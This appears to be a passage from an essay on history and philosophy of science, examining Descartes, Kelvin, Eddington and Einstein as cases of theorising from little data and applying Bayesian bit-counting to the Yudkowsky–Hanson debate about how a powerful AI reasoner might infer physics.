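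Descartes wrote that his seven rules of collision needed no proof because they were self-evident, but in the next section he conceded that experience often seems to contradict them. He explained that the rules apply to perfectly hard bodies isolated from all others, and that no bodies around us are like that because air and other fluids always surround them. As Brading and Stan note in *How physics flew the philosophers' nest* (2021), he held that the rules were true of the tiniest parts of matter even if they failed for the bodies we can observe. The historian René Dugas concluded from Descartes's letters that he had done some collision experiments and had kept his principles when the results disagreed with them. Bussotti and Pisano report this view in *On the Conceptual and Civilization Frames in René Descartes’ Physical Works* (2013). They contrast the *Principles* with his earlier essays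 on refraction and the rainbow, in which he worked closely with measurements and got much of the physics right.

He could have found the trouble without any experiment. Under his fifth rule, a large ball that hits a smaller one at rest carries it along. But a small ball rolling towards a large one, and a large ball rolling towards a small one, are the same collision seen from two different boats. Descartes himself had written that when two touching bodies separate, there is as much motion in one as in the other. Bussotti and Pisano add an argument from continuity. Let B shrink or grow a little at a time while the total size stays at 12, and let B always arrive at speed 1:

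| Sizes of B and C | After the collision, by Descartes's rules | After the collision, by Huygens's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | B goes back at 1, C stays still | B goes back at 1/6, C goes forward at 5/6 |
| 6 and 6 | B goes back, C goes forward, and they share the speed | B stops, C goes forward at 1 |
| 7 and 5 | both go forward at 7/12 | B goes forward at 1/6, C goes forward at 7/6 |

Descartes's rules imply that adding a grain of matter to B changes its motion from rebounding at full speed to moving forward at half speed. The rules of the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens imply that B's velocity passes smoothly through zero as its mass increases.

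Huygens worked out the correct rules in the 1650s and described them to people in London in 1661. Christopher Wren and the astronomer Lawrence Rooke, who had been colliding balls on threads, set him some test cases, and he calculated the results they had already found by experiment. The Royal Society's *On the collision of bodies* records that when Wren presented his theory in December 1668, several members confirmed that they had watched those earlier trials. John Wallis sent in rules for bodies that don't rebound, and Huygens's paper arrived early in 1669. In *Oeuvres complètes. Tome VI. Correspondance 1666-1669*, Huygens contradicts Descartes. He states that any body, however small and slow, gives some motion to a larger one at rest, and that a collision can increase or reduce the total of size times speed. In the top row of the table, that total rises from 5 to 6⅔.

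The naturalist Francis Willughby objected to Wren's theory in *Animadversiones in novam theoriam motus*, listing six collisions in which it would fail to preserve Descartes's quantity of motion. The Royal Society's secretary thanked him and asked whether he had any experiments against the theory.

Huygens also reasoned his way to his rules, so this was not simply a victory of experiment over reasoning. Van Holten sets out the argument in *On Huygens’ derivation of the laws of elastic collisions* (2025). Huygens assumed that two equal hard balls that meet at equal speeds bounce back at the same speeds, and that collisions follow the same laws on a steadily moving boat as on the bank. Suppose one ball lies still and an equal ball hits it at speed 2. Seen from a boat moving at speed 1 in the same direction, each ball approaches at speed 1, so each rebounds at speed 1. Seen from the bank, the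 moving ball has stopped and the other is moving at speed 2. For unequal balls, Huygens used Galileo's law that the square of a falling body's speed is proportional to the height of its fall, and the principle that the common centre of gravity of several weights cannot rise by itself. Together these imply that the total of size times speed squared is the same before and after the collision.

Smith (2006), in *The vis viva dispute*, points out that Huygens chose premises he was sure Descartes's followers accepted. Nearly everything he needed was in print by 1644. This case is awkward for the critics, because Huygens reasoned better than Descartes and got the right answer from much the same information. It is almost as awkward for anyone who hopes to do without experiments. Wallis's rules are correct for balls that stick together and Huygens's for balls that rebound perfectly, and thinking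 about collisions in general does not reveal which kind of ball you have. Descartes's rules mixed the two cases. The bottom row of the table, for instance, agrees with Wallis.

His planetary theory also conflicted with facts he could have looked up. He proposed that a whirlpool of fine matter carried the planets around the Sun. Newton objected that, for each planet to sweep out equal areas in equal times, the whirlpool's periods would have to grow as the square of the distance from the Sun, but the planets' actual periods grow as the distance to the power 3/2. Johannes Kepler had published both the equal-areas law and the 3/2 power law by 1619.

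Still, Descartes did not think that reasoning could replace observation. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), he wrote that his principles had led him to the heavens, the stars, the Earth, water and fire, but that he got stuck on more particular things. The principles were so general that he could deduce almost every particular effect in more than one way, and he had to find out which way was the true one. The only remedy, he wrote, was to look for experiments that would come out differently depending on the explanation. He needed so many that his income would not pay for them "though it were a thousand times larger than it is".

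Descartes, usually held up as the model of pure deduction, clearly describes both underdetermination and how to resolve it in that passage. He also says there that he has never observed anything his principles could not explain. He meant this as a point in their favor, but a theory that could have explained every possible result gains very little support from explaining the actual one.

### Atoms as smoke rings

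In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proved that a vortex in a frictionless fluid can neither begin nor die out. Nine years later, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, watched Peter Guthrie Tait send smoke rings across a room, where they bounced off each other and quivered. Thomson proposed that atoms were vortex rings in the ether, the invisible fluid that most physicists then believed filled space.

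The vortex theory explained many facts about atoms from a few assumptions. According to the theory, atoms last forever because vortices in a perfect fluid do. There are different elements because a ring can be knotted in different ways, and each element gives off its own colours of light because each knot vibrates in its own way. Tait began to catalogue knots, and this work grew into a branch of mathematics. James Clerk Maxwell admired the theory because it required no invented forces between atoms. He warned that the mathematical difficulties were enormous, but wrote that "the glory of surmounting them would be unique". In 1883 J. J. Thomson, who later discovered the electron, concluded from his calculations that at most six vortices could circle one another stably, and compared this limit with the number of bonds that atoms form.

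Kelvin and his followers assumed that the ether existed and that Newton's mechanics was the final law of its motion. They used general facts, such as the permanence of atoms and the existence of sharp spectral lines. They made little use of the numbers that chemists and spectroscopists had been collecting, because nobody managed to calculate a single element's spectrum or atomic weight from a knot in the ether. The theory also had no convincing account of gravity.

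No experiment ever refuted the vortex atom theory. Kelvin spent years trying to prove that even a simple vortex ring was stable, and by the end of the 1880s he had come to doubt that it was. Younger physicists moved on to other problems, and by about 1890 little was left of the programme. The historian Helge Kragh subtitled his history of it *A Victorian Theory of Everything*. Over two decades the theory's supporters made almost no predictions precise enough for an experiment to contradict, so measurement had little to do with either Kelvin's hopes or his later doubts.

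### Einstein's thirty years

People usually illustrate the later Einstein's reasoning with a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1933. He told his audience that our experience so far entitles us to believe that nature realises the simplest mathematical ideas, and that in a certain sense "pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed". Between these two statements he also said that experience remains the only judge of whether a mathematical construction is useful to physics, but people who quote the lecture often leave this out. He wanted mathematics to suggest the theory and observation to test it, and by 1933 he saw the success of general relativity as proof that this worked.

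From the mid-1920s until his death in 1955, Einstein looked for a single set of field equations covering gravity and electromagnetism. He assumed that the world consists of continuous fields, that the right equations would be the simplest ones with the right symmetry, and that quantum behaviour would eventually follow from them. The facts he wanted the equations to reproduce were essentially those of 1916: gravity as general relativity describes it, electromagnetism as Maxwell describes it, and the existence of charged particles.

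Meanwhile physicists were using quantum mechanics, developed in 1925 and 1926, to explain atoms, chemical bonds and metals. Einstein accepted its predictions but thought it incomplete and refused to build on it. Physicists found the neutron in 1932, and within three years Enrico Fermi and Hideki Yukawa had proposed theories of two further forces, both acting inside the nucleus. Neither force had a place in Einstein's equations, which were meant to unify only gravity and electromagnetism.

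Einstein changed theories several times, though. In 1925 he tried a version in which the quantity that describes distances in space and time loses its usual symmetry, and in 1928 he switched to a geometry in which directions at distant points can be compared. In 1929 Wolfgang Pauli asked him what had become of the explanation of Mercury's orbit and the bending of light, which general relativity had accounted for and the new theory apparently did not. Pauli offered to bet that Einstein would give the theory up within a year. It took somewhat longer, but in 1932 Einstein wrote to Pauli admitting that Pauli had been right. Einstein also worked on five-dimensional theories in the 1930s, and from 1945 he returned to something like the 1925 version. Around 1950, Leopold Infeld and others found that charged particles in this last version did not respond properly to electric fields, so it failed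 to account for facts known since the eighteenth century.

Einstein proposed theories, checked them against what was known about gravity and electromagnetism, and dropped several of them. But he would not let newer evidence change the kind of theory he considered.

### Eddington's 137

The statistician I. J. Good writes in *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology* that Einstein and Eddington also both believed the constants of nature could be calculated from qualitative assumptions, as π can be calculated from the assumptions of Euclid's geometry. Eddington acted on this belief much more boldly than Einstein did.

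His best-known target was the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. It is a pure number with the same value in any system of units, and it is close to 1/137. Kragh (2015), in *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*, tells how Eddington came to it. In 1929 he reworked the equation for the electron that Paul Dirac had published the year before and obtained, for the inverse of the constant,

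16 + ½ × 16 × 15 = 136.

Eddington got 136 by counting the independent entries in a symmetrical table with 16 rows and 16 columns, 16 on the diagonal and 120 above it. Measurements were giving about 137. He wrote that he could not persuade himself that the fault lay with the theory. But the measurements did not move towards 136, and he added one to his figure for the electron, reasoning that any two elementary particles in the universe are indistinguishable. *Eddington & Uncertainty* records that he gave 137 in 1930, 136 again in 1931, and 137 from then on. In 1932 he described 137 as the result of "pure deduction".

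By then the deduction had followed the measurement. The claim is weaker still in *Fundamental Theory*, published after Eddington's death. According to *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics*, he took the constant as a starting principle in that book instead of deriving it.

By a rough estimate, Eddington's match was worth about 3.4 bits of evidence. Suppose that a worthless derivation is equally likely to produce any of the 900 three-digit integers. The chance that it produces the one nearest the measured value is 1 in 900, so a hit is worth log₂ 900, or just under ten bits. But Eddington had some freedom in what he could count as a hit. Good lists seven integers that are prominent in the theory: 4, 6, 10, 16, 120, 136 and 256. Suppose Eddington would have accepted any of them, either unchanged or with one added or subtracted, as a match with any of four versions of the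 constant, for instance with or without a factor of 2π. That gives him 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 chances, so we subtract log₂ 84, or 6.4 bits. The remaining 3.4 bits amount to odds of roughly 11 to 1, to be weighed against whatever prior one gives to the idea that the constant is a whole number at all. The figure of four versions is a guess, and a less charitable reader could easily assume enough freedom to eliminate the remaining bits.

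Later measurements showed that the inverse of the fine-structure constant is not exactly 137. *Attempts at a determination of the fine-structure constant from first principles (2014)* gives it as about 137.036. Good quotes a 1989 value with an uncertainty of about one in the sixth decimal place, so 137 is off by some 32,000 times the measurement error.

Eddington's other constants follow the same pattern. He calculated the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's as the ratio of the two solutions of a quadratic equation, 10*x*² − 136*x* + 1 = 0, and got 1847.6. The observed ratio was 1836.3. In his later theory he changed the last term from 1 to (137/136)^(5/6), which gives 1836.34. This closer agreement should count for less because it depends on a choice as unusual as an exponent of five sixths.

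The Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, is a more telling case. Eddington's theory gave 528 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and a later version gave 572. The observed value at the time was about 560, and Kragh reports that Eddington took the agreement as support for his approach. But that measurement was wrong, and the modern value is around 70. A derivation from pure thought should not reproduce a measurement error, so the agreement must have come from luck or from choices Eddington made along the way.

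Eddington took as certain that the laws of physics reflect the way the human mind organises experience. He wrote that an intelligence that knew our system of thought but nothing about our universe should therefore be able to work out all the physics we have learned by experiment. He aimed his derivations at the measured values of the constants, and he set aside most of what his colleagues were doing with quantum mechanics. Seventy per cent of the references in his papers on the theory are to his own work, when about ten per cent was normal in physics. *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory* describes a conference at which he assumed everybody accepted his value, and the other physicists told him, very politely, that he was contradicting ordinary quantum mechanics and relativity.

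Good thought that this kind of number-matching could be done honestly, and he tried it on a formula of his own. The neutron is slightly heavier than the proton, and Good proposed that the difference, as a fraction of the proton's mass, equals 136/720 times the fine-structure constant, with a tiny adjustment to the constant. He lowered the formula's prior probability for every choice he had made. He divided it by three because he could have used the neutron's mass or the average instead of the proton's. He gave the number 136 a probability of between a tenth and a quarter of having any physical significance, and assigned further small probabilities to the denominator being a whole number and to its being 720. This gave the adjusted formula a prior of between 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 1,800. The close fit gave a likelihood ratio of 83,000, and he ended with odds of between 2 and 46 to 1 in favour.

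The formula has since failed. The mass ratio recommended in 2018 by CODATA, the committee that compiles the constants, is about twelve standard errors away from it. Good's bookkeeping was far more careful than Eddington's, but he was still too optimistic, probably because it is very hard for someone who has already found one formula to list all the others they would have been pleased with.

### The same mistakes in Bayesian terms

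Descartes's prior was too confident. The damage this does is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose a reasoner gives 99 per cent to Descartes's collision rules as written and 1 per cent to the rules plus his excuse, a surrounding fluid that could produce any of a hundred distinguishable results with equal probability. He gives zero probability to Huygens's rules. Then someone rolls a small ball into a larger one, and the larger one moves just as Huygens would have calculated. Say this result has a probability of 0.001 under the rules as written, to allow for measurement error, 0.01 under the rules with the fluid, and 0.9 under Huygens's rules. The reasoner updates correctly after each collision. The last column shows the result for another reasoner, who started with the same opinions except that he gave Huygens's rules one chance in a million.

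| Collisions seen | Descartes's rules as written | Descartes's rules plus fluid | Huygens's rules, from a prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 3 | 9% | 91% | 98.5% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The reasoner who allowed one chance in a million needs three collisions to change his mind. The one who allowed none never does, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. His induction is flawless, yet he ends up virtually certain of the rules plus the fluid, as Descartes was. The only hint that something is wrong is that his favourite theory gave the ten results a probability of 10⁻²⁰. He may take that as a reason to think of new theories, but Bayes's rule does not require it, and inventing one would be abduction.

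Kelvin and Einstein considered too narrow a range of hypotheses, which amounts to giving everything outside that range a prior of zero. Kelvin considered only arrangements of one mechanical fluid, and the atom turned out not to be one. Einstein compared a fair number of theories, but they were all theories of continuous fields that didn't have quantum mechanics as their foundation. He also left out the nuclear evidence, although nuclear forces were known by 1935 and a Bayesian is supposed to condition on everything she knows.

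Eddington made choices after seeing the measured value. In Bayesian terms, his move from 136 to 137 replaced one hypothesis with another, and the new one should have had a lower prior to account for all the other amendments he could have made. He gave it at least as high a prior as the old one, then counted its agreement with the measured value as a success.

### Does this help the induction reply?

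None of these men simply deduced a theory from principles and stopped, which weakens the defenders' usual reply. Descartes wanted more experiments than he could afford. Kelvin started from smoke rings, and Einstein gave up one theory after another when they failed to recover known facts. Even Eddington, who came closest to pure deduction, changed his answer when laboratory measurements contradicted it. They were all doing a rough sort of induction, with very strong priors and little data. Einstein's belief that nature realises the simplest mathematical ideas resembles Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight, and a machine that had seen three frames of video would have to rely on such a belief at least as heavily as he did. A critic can therefore say that the comparison is fair, because the AI in the thought experiments would work much as the later Einstein did, only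 faster.

But the defender can answer that these are errors by Bayesian standards, and that a reasoner who kept to those standards would not make them. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory, so it cannot rule out Huygens's theory in advance. It gives less weight to a theory with an exponent of five sixths, because specifying the exponent lengthens the program. And it conditions on the whole record, so it cannot leave out the nucleus. The best evidence for this side is that Descartes and Huygens had nearly the same information, and Huygens, who reasoned better, derived the right laws of collision from it.

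I think the defender has the stronger case here, but she has had to change her claim. She first said that the AI would do something different in kind from what the a priori physicists did, and the history does not support that. It does support the claim that the AI might do the same sort of thing with fewer mistakes, but whether it would depends on the particular machine. Bayes's rule does not supply the hypotheses or the prior. Any real system will consider a limited range of theories, and its builders may not know what they have left out. Enough evidence can overcome a tiny prior on the true theory, but a webcam may not provide enough.

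A theorist can avoid a mistake without making a discovery. A careful Bayesian in Eddington's position in 1929 would have given 136 a low probability and dropped it when the measurements came in. She would have been right, but she still would not have known why the inverse fine-structure constant is 137.036. Nobody has explained the value since, and physicists still get it by measurement.

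## How often have theories built on little data turned out right?

Descartes, Kelvin, Eddington and the later Einstein are a biased sample, because critics picked them for having failed. Other theorists also worked from little new data but got the right answer, as the younger Einstein did with general relativity. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2007 about how much Einstein's success shows.

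### The 27-bit argument

In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky defends a seemingly arrogant remark attributed to Einstein. In 1919 two British expeditions, one led by Eddington, photographed a solar eclipse to test whether the Sun bends starlight as general relativity predicts. When asked what he would have done if the measurements had contradicted the theory, Einstein supposedly replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." Historians have doubts about the story, and that December Einstein told Eddington that the theory would have to go if another predicted effect, the reddening of light from massive bodies, did not exist. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on whether Einstein made the remark.

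Suppose there are 100 million possible theories, all equally probable, and one is true. To give the true one better than even odds, a reasoner needs a likelihood ratio of about 100 million to one, or 27 bits of evidence. A test that a wrong theory passes one time in a million supplies only 20 bits, and about a hundred wrong theories would pass it along with the right one. Yudkowsky's main claim is that a reasoner needs most of the 27 bits just to think of the right theory. Someone with 20 bits has no reason to notice one of the hundred or so remaining candidates in particular, since all are equally well supported. A hunch needs the same evidence, because it is also a process in a brain and has to get its information from somewhere.

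So when the equations of general relativity first occurred to Einstein, he must already have had enough evidence to single them out, and probably far more than enough. If locating the theory took 29.3 bits of evidence, it would be an odd coincidence for his reading in physics to have given him exactly 29.5, enough to notice the theory but barely enough to favour it. On this view, Einstein was entitled to be nearly certain before anyone observed the eclipse.

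Hanson replied that most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein's being right does not show that he had good reason to think so. "He could have been a lucky draw from the same process," Hanson wrote. Yudkowsky answered that he had chosen Einstein because Einstein had already been "lucky" once, with special relativity, and that even a remote chance of being right takes a lot of evidence. Another commenter asked whether people don't frequently propose complex theories that turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky replied that they do, but that they don't propose quintillions of wrong theories for every right one. Even if there were ten wrong theories for each right one, he argued, the successful theorists must have had massive evidence. He thought the others had probably suffered from bad evidence or bad thinking, and that few had reasoned well from almost enough evidence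 and then guessed wrong.

### Ninety-seven bits and ten per cent

Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible theories, and one in ten of the theories people propose is correct. Someone picking at random would be right once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. People's proposals are therefore right more often than random picks by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰/10, or about 97 bits.

Survivorship bias cannot explain this. If *N* people guess at random and we remember only the one who was right, luck can account for about log₂ *N* bits. Ten thousand physicists guessing once each would account for about 13 of the hundred bits, and even the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived would account for only about 37. Yudkowsky is right that theorists who succeed one time in ten must know a great deal.

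But if all we know about a theorist is that he has just proposed a theory, the theory deserves only 10 per cent confidence, which makes it nine times as likely to be wrong as right. Raising its odds from 1:9 to 99:1 takes a likelihood ratio of 891, or about ten more bits of evidence. The theorist already has 97 of the 107 bits he needs to reach 99:1.

| Share of proposals that are correct | Bits used to narrow down 2¹⁰⁰ theories | Further bits needed for 99% confidence |
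|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 97 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 93 | 13 |
| 1 in a million | 80 | 27 |

Hanson and Yudkowsky are therefore mostly talking about different columns. The middle column hardly depends on the success rate, so the claim that good theorists have massive evidence holds under almost any reasonable guess about that rate. How confident those theorists should be, however, depends almost entirely on it.

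The 97 bits need not all come from data. The example gave every theory the same prior, but a theorist with a sound sense of what laws look like might start by giving the true theory a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. That prior supplies 60 of the bits and leaves 37 for the data. The theorist still has to get the prior from somewhere, whether from a lifetime of watching things fall, from studying other laws, or from luck. A strong sense of what laws look like can also be wrong, as Eddington's was, though it was as strong as Einstein's.

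One commenter tried to answer Hanson with Bayes's rule, but left out theorists who have some evidence but not enough. The commenter assumed that one theorist in a thousand has sufficient evidence and is then right 95 per cent of the time, while a theorist with no evidence is right once in 100 million. On those numbers, a theorist who turns out to be right almost certainly had sufficient evidence. But if 300 of the thousand have enough evidence to narrow the field to ten theories and then guess, about 30 of them will be right, and someone who turns out to be right had sufficient evidence only about 3 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but Hanson's objection works well if luck means a one-in-ten guess after a well-informed search.

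Yudkowsky's point that Einstein had succeeded before is a better reply, but its strength depends on why theorists fail. Suppose one theorist in ten has a lasting gift and is right 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are right 1 per cent of the time. About one proposal in ten is then correct overall. The success of special relativity would raise the probability that Einstein had the gift from 10 to 91 per cent, and the probability that his next theory was right to 82 per cent. If instead every theorist narrows the options to ten theories and picks one at random, the probability that his next theory was right stays at 10 per cent despite the earlier success. Einstein's thirty years of failed unified theories count against a lasting gift of that strength. His notes and letters from the years before 1915 show more closely how reliable he was while developing general relativity.

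### What Einstein had to go on

In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky returns to general relativity and writes that Einstein had almost no experimental data except an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which he used only to check the finished theory. In Yudkowsky's account, Einstein inferred the character of physical law from the laws already known, then wrote down the simplest theory of gravity with that character. Yudkowsky counts this as induction from a prior over the possible characters of physical law, already updated on the other laws.

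He also imagines another Earth where physicists spent decades correcting Newton's theory each time atomic clocks or bent starlight contradicted it, and eventually combined the corrections into general relativity. People there would say that nobody, not even a perfect Bayesian, could have found the theory from Mercury's orbit alone. Scientists may use far more data than a theory requires, as the mathematics of Solomonoff induction also implies.

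Yudkowsky's "almost no data" is misleading, though. By 1913 Einstein wanted his theory to meet at least these conditions:

- All bodies fall with the same acceleration.
- Special relativity holds where gravity is negligible.
- Energy and momentum are conserved.
- Newton's law of gravity holds approximately for weak fields and slow bodies.
- The equations keep their form in any system of coordinates, a property called general covariance.

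The first four summarize a great many observations. Loránd Eötvös had tested the equal fall of different materials to better than one part in ten million. Special relativity grew out of a century of experiments on electricity and magnetism, and Newton's law summed up more than two centuries of planetary astronomy. Einstein needed few new observations because earlier physicists had summarized the old ones in laws, which a machine that starts with three frames of a falling apple does not have.

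The fifth condition came from philosophy, and Einstein thought it would make all motion relative, including acceleration. Erich Kretschmann objected in 1917 that a clever enough theorist can write almost any theory in a generally covariant form. Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, argues that principles of this kind gave the theory a poor logical foundation, and that judgements made independently of experience about how theories have to be are "rarely successful". He credits much of the theory's success to more modest requirements, above all the conservation of energy and momentum, which Einstein wouldn't give up when they clashed with his grander ideas.

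How many theories satisfy all the conditions? General relativity describes gravity by the metric, a set of ten quantities at each point that fix the distances and times between neighbouring events. Its field equations, which say how matter shapes the metric, are

*G* + Λ*g* = (8π*k*/*c*⁴) *T*.

Here *g* is the metric, *G* is a measure of curvature built from it, *T* describes the energy and momentum of matter, *k* is Newton's gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. The cosmological constant, Λ, is the only number that Newton's theory does not fix. In 1971 David Lovelock proved that in four dimensions the left-hand side must have this form, up to an overall factor, if it contains no derivatives of the metric beyond the second and is automatically compatible with the conservation of energy and momentum.

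Commenters under *Einstein's Arrogance* disagreed about how much this shows. One argued that the equation is simple and has few serious rivals. Another replied that any equation looks simple when written as A = B, and that *G* and *T* would each fill a page if written in terms of the metric. A third pointed to theories with extra powers of the curvature, which satisfy most of the same conditions. The most useful comment was that the choice is narrow once a theorist has decided to describe gravity by curved spacetime, so most of the bits were needed to reach that decision. Particle physicists, however, later derived the same equations without starting from curvature. Pitts (2016), in *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability*, notes that their methods resemble the more physical half of Einstein's, which relied on Newton's law, energy conservation and an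 analogy with electromagnetism. The conditions do leave very little room for other equations, at least for someone who applies them correctly.

### Six sets of equations

Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein did all his armchair reasoning without making a mistake that needed further experiments to correct. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that Einstein spent a long time between 1913 and 1915 on a wrong theory, and gave it up partly because its prediction for Mercury was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

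Einstein published six sets of field equations between 1912 and 1915.

| Date | What was wrong with the equations |
|---|---|
| February 1912 | Masses fixed to a rigid frame could set themselves in motion |
| March 1912 | They covered only unchanging fields, and acceleration matched gravity only in infinitely small regions |
| 1913 | They failed for rotation and gave the wrong orbit for Mercury |
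| 4 November 1915 | They held only in a restricted class of coordinates |
| 11 November 1915 | They required all matter to be electromagnetic in origin |
| 25 November 1915 | Nothing yet found |

Einstein had come close to the final field equations three years earlier. In the winter of 1912–13 he worked in Zurich with Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and old classmate, and kept his calculations in a notebook that survives. On one page he wrote down a quantity built from Riemann's measure of curvature and labelled it the probable gravitation tensor. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, point out that it gives the same equations he published on 4 November 1915.

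Einstein dropped this approach for several reasons, and historians still argue over their relative weight. On his web page about the notebook, Norton describes one mistake that was enough to defeat it. Einstein assumed that in a weak, unchanging field only one of the ten components of the metric varies from place to place. The editors at the Einstein Papers Project call the assumption plausible, but it is incompatible with the final theory, in which other components vary too. According to Janssen and Renn, he also treated a convenient choice of coordinates as if it were part of the theory. He had written down the right kind of equation and rejected it by reasoning from a false belief about weak fields.

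Instead he and Grossmann published the theory historians call the *Entwurf*, German for "draft". Einstein soon found arguments in its favour. In August 1913 he convinced himself that generally covariant equations could not fix the metric in a region empty of matter, so he no longer saw his equations' lack of general covariance as a flaw. He also checked whether the theory treated rotation as he wanted, and numerical errors made it seem to pass, according to the Einstein Papers Project. In November 1914 he published a proof that the conservation of energy and momentum allowed only the *Entwurf* equations, but both the proof and the equations were wrong. His mistake is a reason for caution about arguments that few equations satisfy his conditions.

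In March 1914 Einstein told a friend that he no longer had "the slightest doubt" about the *Entwurf* theory. Nature shows us only the tail of the lion, he wrote, but he was sure that a lion was attached to it. In a letter to his friend Michele Besso that year, quoted in AIP's *Einstein's portrait*, he wrote, "I do not doubt any more the correctness of the whole system", whether or not the eclipse observation succeeded. The *Entwurf* theory predicted half the bending of starlight that general relativity does, so good photographs of the August 1914 eclipse would have counted against it. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to measure the bending, but the Russians interned them when the First World War broke out.

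Mercury's orbit had given Einstein reason to doubt his *Entwurf* theory since 1913. The planet's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly round, and Newton's theory left about 45 arcseconds a century of this motion unexplained, give or take 5. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe how Einstein and Besso calculated the *Entwurf* prediction in June 1913. At first they got 1,821 arcseconds, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and the formula squares its mass. Einstein wrote "independently checked" next to the result. Besso seems to have found the error first, and the corrected figure was 18. Einstein kept quiet about this figure and carried on with the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn think it was perfectly rational to carry on, since the theory had explained part of the anomaly and something else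 might have explained the rest.

So Aaronson is right about the detour but overstates Mercury's role in ending it. In his letter to Arnold Sommerfeld of 28 November 1915, Einstein lists three reasons for abandoning the *Entwurf* equations. They failed for rotation, they gave Mercury's perihelion an advance of 18 arcseconds per century instead of 45, and his uniqueness proof did not work. He had known the second reason since 1913. He found the other two by redoing his own calculations in September and October 1915, and he could have done that in 1914 without new data.

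He then went back to the notebook's approach and published four papers on consecutive Thursdays. The equations of 11 and 25 November, with *R* for a measure of curvature and κ for a constant, were

*R* = −κ*T* and *R* = −κ(*T* − ½*g*τ),

where τ is a single number computed from *T*. On 18 November, between the two, he announced that the theory gave 43 arcseconds for Mercury. He had calculated this from the 11 November equations, which were still wrong. Outside the Sun there is no matter, *T* and τ are zero, and both equations become *R* = 0, so they predict the same orbit. Mercury showed that he had the right kind of theory but could not choose between these two versions of it. He chose the second because it allowed for ordinary matter and made the energy of matter and the energy of the gravitational field count in the same way.

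The agreement with Mercury's orbit was still very strong evidence. Philosophers dispute whether a fact that a theorist already knew can confirm his theory, and *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) discusses Mercury as a case. In Bayesian terms, the most important question is how easily Einstein could have arranged the fit. Newton's theory had already fixed the strength of gravity, so Einstein had no number left to adjust, whereas Eddington had added 1 to his original 136 to reach 137. But Einstein had dropped an earlier theory partly because it didn't match Mercury's orbit, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

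### Why nobody can state the base rate

A commenter on *Einstein's Speed* asked what percentage of the scientists who used Einstein's method were right. Nobody seems to have counted, and counting them would be hard.

Failures leave fewer traces than successes. Yudkowsky calls part of this problem a priority bias, since people remember whoever reached the truth first, often the person who took the biggest chance on the least evidence. He adds, "Never forget all the famous historical cases where attempted armchair reasoning lost." Historians know about Einstein's failed 1913 calculation for Mercury only because the pages ended up with Besso, and Janssen and Renn think Einstein would almost certainly have thrown them away. Suppose the record contains one success for every nine failures, but nine in ten failures left no trace. The true success rate is then 1 in 91, and the confidence a theorist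 deserves drops from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

People also remember their successes as owing more to pure reasoning than they did. Late in life Einstein claimed that only the formal principle of general covariance could have led him to his equations. Janssen and Renn call such statements highly misleading, because he had relied just as much on energy conservation and the analogy with electromagnetism. They add that he used this version of events to justify his search for a unified theory by mathematics alone. A survey based on what successful theorists say about their methods would overstate how often pure reasoning succeeds.

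The success rate also depends on what counts as a separate theory and what counts as right. One correct set of field equations out of six is a rate of 17 per cent, but if the first five were drafts of a single theory, the rate is 100 per cent. David Hilbert may not be an independent second success. He submitted very similar equations five days before Einstein, but he had heard Einstein lecture that summer, and his page proofs show that he had also accepted Einstein's mistaken argument against general covariance. Most physicists expect general relativity to break down where quantum effects matter, so if only exact truth counts, there may be no successes.

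The human rate may also be a poor guide to a much better reasoner. Several of Einstein's errors, including his botched arithmetic on rotation and his false uniqueness proof, were mistakes in reasoning that he could have corrected without more data. A machine that avoided such errors would have a higher success rate from the same information. But it still could not have used Mercury's orbit to choose between the equations of 11 and 25 November. A machine might also be better than Einstein at judging how confident to be, which would let it keep a rejected theory at a low probability instead of dropping it for three years, as Einstein did.

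The record supports the claim that strong reasoners can cut an enormous field of theories down to a short list with hardly any new data. Einstein had a near-correct equation in his notebook about five months after he moved to Zurich, and no new measurement had prompted it. Critics who treat the failures of a priori physicists as proof that this is impossible leave out the best case against them. But the same notebook is poor support for declaring a theory true without a test. Einstein threw out that equation, published a worse one and defended it for two years with the sort of confidence that Yudkowsky's argument would have supported. At that stage a theorist may lack only about ten bits of evidence, but those bits separate the true theory from its closest rivals, and reasoning has already done what it could to tell them apart. Sometimes existing data contain the missing bits, as the data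 on Mercury's orbit did in 1915, and a reasoner with access to those data needs no new experiment.

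## Would more computing power have saved the failed theories?

Some of Einstein's mistakes between 1913 and 1915 were slips in algebra and arithmetic that a modern computer would have caught. Defenders of powerful inference might hope that a much faster reasoner would have avoided the other failures too. A theorist has to find candidate theories, derive what each one predicts, and check the predictions against data. More computing power would have helped only where a lack of it was holding back one of these jobs.

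### What held each theorist back

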